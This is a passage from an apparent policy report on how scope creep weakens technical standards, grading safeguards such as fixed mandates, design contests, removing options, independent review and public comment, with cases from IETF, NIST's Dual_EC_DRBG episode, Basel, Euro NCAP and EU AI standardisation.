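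| Euro NCAP | New tests, from seat-belt reminders to rescue | Cars with more stars protect people better | Strongest: 202,360 crashes | Newer cars, new laws and careful buyers |

A document's length is a poor guide to these effects. The ESP standard nearly doubled in length in 2005 and became safer, while the number of risks in NIST's AI profile fell by one as its list of actions shrank.

The cases are also far from a random sample, because people know about them only when something went conspicuously wrong or right. Readers can learn from them how added scope does damage, but not how often. Simcoe's main sample alone held 2,601 Internet Drafts, and researchers have probably examined very few of those as closely as IPsec or TLS.

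A standard that nobody uses rarely causes a breach, so its failure attracts less attention. Gutmann's *The Anatomy of a Dysfunctional Standards Body* counts 70 documents, totalling 2,356 pages, from a single IETF working group on digital certificates. One lets a certificate carry audio, and many have no known implementation. Gutmann is a fierce critic of the IETF and picks examples that suit his case.

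### Which additions do damage

An addition is most dangerous when it can make another part of the standard unsafe. Researchers found that resumption in TLS became insecure when combined with delayed authentication, and some ways of using IPsec's two protocols together exposed data. Reviewers have to check such features together as well as individually.

Most of the tests Euro NCAP has added are independent of the others. For example, how a car performs in a side impact with a pole doesn't change how it performs in a frontal crash. The tests affect each other only when Euro NCAP combines their scores or divides its budget between them, so adding a test is much safer. Some additions to a standard even make each other more effective, as the leverage minimum and the risk weights do in the Basel rules.

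A weak option endangers anyone whose system accepts it, however good the rest of the standard is, while an extra duty takes a little time from everyone who has to follow, test or review the standard. The evidence of harm is much better for weak options, because researchers can demonstrate an attack. It is harder to show that a reviewer with one more free week would have found a flaw.

The best evidence on overstretched reviewers comes from NIST's cryptography work. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes reports by seven outside experts. One of them, Bart Preneel of KU Leuven, thought NIST had published so many documents in 15 years that most researchers could not keep up. He believed this had led to some poor decisions and that some documents had probably received too little review. Edward Felten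 of Princeton found that NIST's own staff had to divide limited time among many projects. These reports describe dilution directly, though they are expert judgements rather than counts of missed flaws.

### Who sets the scope

Members largely set the scope of IETF standards, while governments set it for Basel and for NIST's AI guidance. At JTC 21, the Commission requests some standards and the committee chooses others. Where members decide, an addition usually has a sponsor who will resist its removal. A government body can act faster, as NIST did when it halved the actions in its AI profile.

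Writing rules quickly doesn't guarantee that they will be shorter or safer. The Basel accords kept growing even though no commercial banks sat on the committee. A new administration can also change a framework's scope for political reasons, as the Trump administration did with NIST's AI framework.

Euro NCAP may have found a better balance between industry expertise and independence. Carmakers contribute expertise but are not members of the group that drafts the ratings. This is only one case, however, and crash protection is easier to measure than most of the harms that AI standards cover.

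### Grading the safeguards

The grades below rate the evidence for each safeguard. The highest would require outcome data, meaning counts of harm with and without the safeguard. The middle grade requires a comparison of versions or results from before and after the safeguard was used. The lowest is for safeguards supported only by reasoning.

| Safeguard | Best support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
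| Fixed mandate with a pause on new items | Reasoning only | Useful proposals have to wait |
| Written goals | Reasoning only | Time to agree on them |
| Contest between complete designs | Before-and-after comparison | Expensive to run |
| Removal of options | Before-and-after comparison | Old and new products may not work together |
| Two independent implementations | Reasoning only | Documents stall |
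| Independent analysis before release | Before-and-after comparison | Months of expert work |
| Floors | Before-and-after comparison, of ratings only | Small errors can change a result |
| Power to block a draft | Reasoning only | Delays to good changes as well as bad |
| Public comment | Before-and-after comparison, with mixed results | Time to answer comments |
| Published membership | Reasoning only | Loss of confidentiality |
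| Rules written by the regulator | Reasoning only | Needs expert staff and invites political pressure |

No safeguard gets the highest grade. For example, injury records support Euro NCAP's ratings as a whole, but nobody has separated the effect of the floors from that of the rest of the rating.

### A fixed mandate and written goals

A fixed mandate lists what a committee has to deliver, and a pause stops members from starting anything else in the meantime. CEN and CENELEC paused new AI proposals in September 2025, but most of the requested standards were still in development ten months later. This was a weak test of the pause because existing side projects continued.

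A mandate can also become outdated, as the requirements for Windows 2000 did. Exact conformance creates a similar risk in product evaluation, because vendors cannot add a requirement that the profile's writers forgot.

Written goals describe the harm to prevent and the attacker to expect. Researchers could show that encryption-only ESP did not meet its own goals because Kent and Atkinson had listed confidentiality among its services. The automated analysis of TLS 1.3 also depended on precise goals. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another expert adviser to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, wanted every NIST security standard to state which threats it addressed.

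Stating goals clearly takes little work unless they have to be precise enough for a computer to check. But a clearly stated goal can still be inadequate. The Windows profile openly assumed that users would be cooperative, and the draft European standard on AI risk openly lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A contest between complete designs

A contest reduces the need for concessions because the organiser chooses one design instead of merging several. Ferguson and Schneier preferred contests to committees, and NIST used one to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), published in 2001. AES replaced DES, the short-key cipher that the 1998 IPsec standard required.

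NIST's predecessor developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s with advice from the NSA and did not explain the design choices. The NSA changed some of the cipher's internal tables, and researchers learned years later that the new tables protected DES against an attack they had not known about when the NSA made the change. The NSA also supported shortening the key to 56 bits.

Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. Felten told the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that the original proposal was a 64-bit key, which would have taken 2⁸, or 256, times as long to search. He knew of no technical reason to shorten the key, although Lipner thought shortening it had made hardware easier to build. At the time, outsiders could not tell that one of the NSA's changes helped them and the other hurt them.

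The AES contest attracted researchers and companies from around the world, and Lipner said it was widely seen as fair. In 2014 Preneel saw no concerns about the security of AES, which had become a worldwide standard. Cryptography had advanced a great deal since the 1970s, so the contest cannot be the only reason AES succeeded.

Preneel wanted NIST to hold more contests but acknowledged that they were expensive and unsuitable for some standards. Ciphers suit contests unusually well because every entry does the same job and judges can compare speed and resistance to attack. Rival designs for an AI risk management standard would be much harder to compare.

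The AES contest also did not limit the number of approved methods, called modes, for using a cipher such as AES to protect data. By 2014 NIST had approved 14, and members of the expert panel discussed whether it had adopted too many too quickly. Preneel thought some modes were fragile and that better ones had been available, though he found no sign of a back door. NIST had chosen some modes to avoid patents or to support existing industry practice, so a contest might not have changed those choices.

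### Removing options

Removing an option from a standard keeps it out of products that follow the new version and spares reviewers from checking it. The IETF made encryption-only ESP optional in 2005 and banned it in 2017, and TLS 1.3 dropped the features behind several attacks. Heartbleed offers some real-world support, since websites without the heartbeat extension were not exposed to the bug. The main drawback is that new products may not work with old ones, so operators often keep older versions running.

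Options can also accumulate again. Gutmann counted 60 published documents and 32 drafts on TLS, totaling just under 2,000 pages, and complained that people could add anything they wanted to TLS 1.3 as an extension. His count covers four versions of TLS and doesn't show that any particular extension is dangerous.

Gutmann gives a more worrying example from SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. A draft standard specified a combination of methods that it described as having a known security vulnerability. The draft advised developers to add a defence first, but Gutmann cites a study that found almost nobody did this correctly. If most people cannot follow a warning, it is better to remove the option.

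### Two working products

The IETF also had a rule that could expose impractical or unnecessary features. Under its 1996 process, a document could not move from the first of three maturity levels to the second until someone reported that at least two products built from different code worked together.

*Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) explains that the IETF relaxed the rule because very few documents had advanced in the previous decade. The IETF merged the top two levels and dropped the formal report. A document can now reach the top level if at least two independent products work together and are in wide use, and if it has no unused features that make the software much more complicated. The IETF also dropped the annual review of unfinished standards, because nobody had been carrying it out.

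*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft replacement for these rules, keeps both conditions. It would still usually let a document enter the first level without any working software. The draft had reached a last call in its working group by July 2026 (IETF, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*).

The IETF's condition about unused features directly targets scope creep, but most documents never reach the stage where it applies. The IETF could make the condition more useful by applying it earlier, though new ideas would then take longer to publish.

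Working products also don't prove that a design is secure. Two products could have exchanged encryption-only ESP traffic successfully while an attacker read it. A committee can ignore a bad result, too. Gutmann describes a test of a certificate protocol in which the issuer could be certain it had issued a certificate while the customer was certain that none had been issued. By his account, the group stopped testing and published the standard anyway.

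### Independent analysis before release

Analysis before release gives people outside the drafting group time to attack a design. For TLS 1.3, about six person-months of analysis exposed the attack on delayed authentication in time for the next draft.

Analysts can make mistakes too. NIST approved GCM, a method of encrypting and authenticating data with a cipher such as AES. Researchers later found errors in the original proof of its security and repaired the proof in 2012. Preneel nevertheless told the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that NIST could have taken more care.

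Volunteers cannot study every draft in this depth. Ellen Richey of Visa, who also advised the committee, suggested paying for independent reviews of proposals that are especially complex or important, or that include parts whose origin people might question. This seems a sensible way to use limited expert time. Salz and Bradner would let the IETF's steering board commission an outside review but would not require one.

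### Floors

Euro NCAP's rising minimum scores for pedestrian protection can change a car's rating, but the Swedish crash studies cannot show how many injuries those minimums prevented.

A floor also makes small errors near the threshold matter more, and the people who run a scheme can later lower the floor, as Euro NCAP did in 2020. Basel's output floor has not yet been through a major crisis.

### Power to block a draft

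Reviewers or voters who can block a draft do not have to persuade its authors. The national bodies used this power against the draft European standard on quality management, but outsiders cannot tell whether the revised version protects people better.

People who can block bad changes to a standard can also block good ones. Gutmann says the chairs of the TLS working group repeatedly delayed his fix for a well-known flaw, then relented after he proposed a vote of no confidence. This is only his side of a dispute over his own proposal, but a block is hard to challenge when the reasons for it are unclear.

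A block may also depend on who holds office, so a document's supporters can wait out an objection even when it is right. An IETF official objected to a document because it used an outdated hash function. Gutmann thought the objection was mistaken, because an attacker would first have to break the encryption around the hash. The document's supporters waited about a year for the official's term to end, and the successor approved the document without comment.

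### Public warnings and a possible back door

Public comment gives outsiders a chance to find problems, but the drafters decide what to do about them. It improved parts of the EU code, such as the rule that might have discouraged research into systemic risks. NIST received clear warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, but kept it for years.

Software needs unpredictable numbers to create encryption keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. The NSA had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added by a defined rule, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself repeatedly.

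In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*. It releases most of *sQ* as its output and uses *sP* to make its next secret. An attacker who sees the output normally cannot work out *sP*. But whoever chooses the points can pick a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. They can then calculate

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This reveals the next secret and lets them predict later outputs, including the material for encryption keys.

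The generator withholds some bits of each output, which the attacker has to guess. If it withholds 16 bits, there are at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. If it withholds 120, there are more than 10³⁶.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Members of a related industry committee learn of the possible back door |
| 2006 | Researchers show a bias in the output; NIST publishes the standard |
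| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson present the possible back door at a cryptography conference |
| September 2013 | Leaked documents describe an NSA programme to weaken encryption; NIST advises against the method within days |
| April 2014 | NIST removes it from the draft revision |

Withholding more bits would have fixed the bias and made the back door impractical, but the NSA said no fix was needed. After Schneier wrote about the problem in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the method. More than 50 certified software or hardware modules eventually included it, and some versions of RSA's BSAFE software library used it by default.

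The experts who advised the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology differed on whether the method had been deliberately sabotaged. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door. Lipner saw no clear sign in NIST's account of deliberate sabotage by either agency, and Preneel did not have enough documents to rule out that NIST was complicit. If there was sabotage, it would explain the method's origin better than scope creep does.

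Ordinary committee habits helped Dual_EC_DRBG survive. Felten noted that standards committees often accept something that seems harmless if one strong-willed member supports it, which resembles Kent's account of IPsec. The drafters also responded to the objection to the NSA's points by letting users generate their own. But the standard recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to be certified. NIST knew of nobody who had sought certification for different points.

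Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, listed what had gone wrong from NIST's side. The agency relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and the committee dismissed outside criticism. The method had a champion on the committee, members wanted existing products to comply, and records were poor. NIST also asked whether it believed the method had a back door, when it should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one.

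NIST then planned to name all co-authors, identify the NSA's contributions, and publish and answer every public comment. It also planned to keep better records, starting each project with a description of the problem or its security requirements. Kelsey thought these procedural changes were mostly not enough without more independent expertise, a different relationship with the NSA and a change of culture. The point about expertise is convincing because NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when it approved the method, and answering an objection publicly is of little use if nobody on the staff can judge whether it is right. It is hard to test whether the reforms worked, since a successful back door would stay secret.

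### Published membership

A public list of members lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, struggled to find people to interview because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public. IETF documents name their authors, so Gutmann could report that ten companies accounted for 35 percent of them. NIST's random-number standard mentioned NSA co-authors only in its acknowledgements, which Kelsey said made the NSA's role hard to see.

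Disclosure doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. A 2008 proposal for TLS, which remained a draft, would have made attacks on Dual_EC_DRBG easier. One of its two authors was an NSA employee, and the text acknowledged support from the US Department of Defense. But Gutmann quotes a security researcher who found that the IETF had hardly discussed or questioned the proposal.

Publishing names can slow a project, because NSA staff need clearance before NIST can credit them. An AI committee should find it easier to list its members' employers. The list could show when several apparently independent members worked for the same company, though not whether their arguments were sound.

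### Rules written by the regulator

The AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications if suitable standards are missing. Before the EU had finished the law, Galvagna recommended that the Commission use this power. Under the EU's usual approach, lawmakers decide how much protection people should have and standards bodies work out the technical details. An EU law on boats, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels. The proposed AI Act asked only for an "appropriate level of accuracy" in biometric systems, which left a political choice to a committee or a company.

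A common specification could set a minimum for a particular use and make the Commission publicly responsible for it. Galvagna also suggested that a public benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoided or answered badly. She acknowledged that her research was inconclusive, partly because she had interviewed few people.

The Commission has not used the power for the AI Act, so there are no results to judge. Results from the older cases are mixed. US officials made certificates easier to compare by favouring fixed profiles for product evaluations. But bank supervisors themselves expanded the Basel accords, and NIST had the authority to refuse the NSA's generator but approved it.

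The Commission would also need experts to write the rules, and it was already using its own staff to check JTC 21's drafts. The power to replace a committee's work might still be useful as a threat, because a committee that expects this to happen has good reason to finish. But the threat is much weaker now that the Commission has said it has no plans to use the power.
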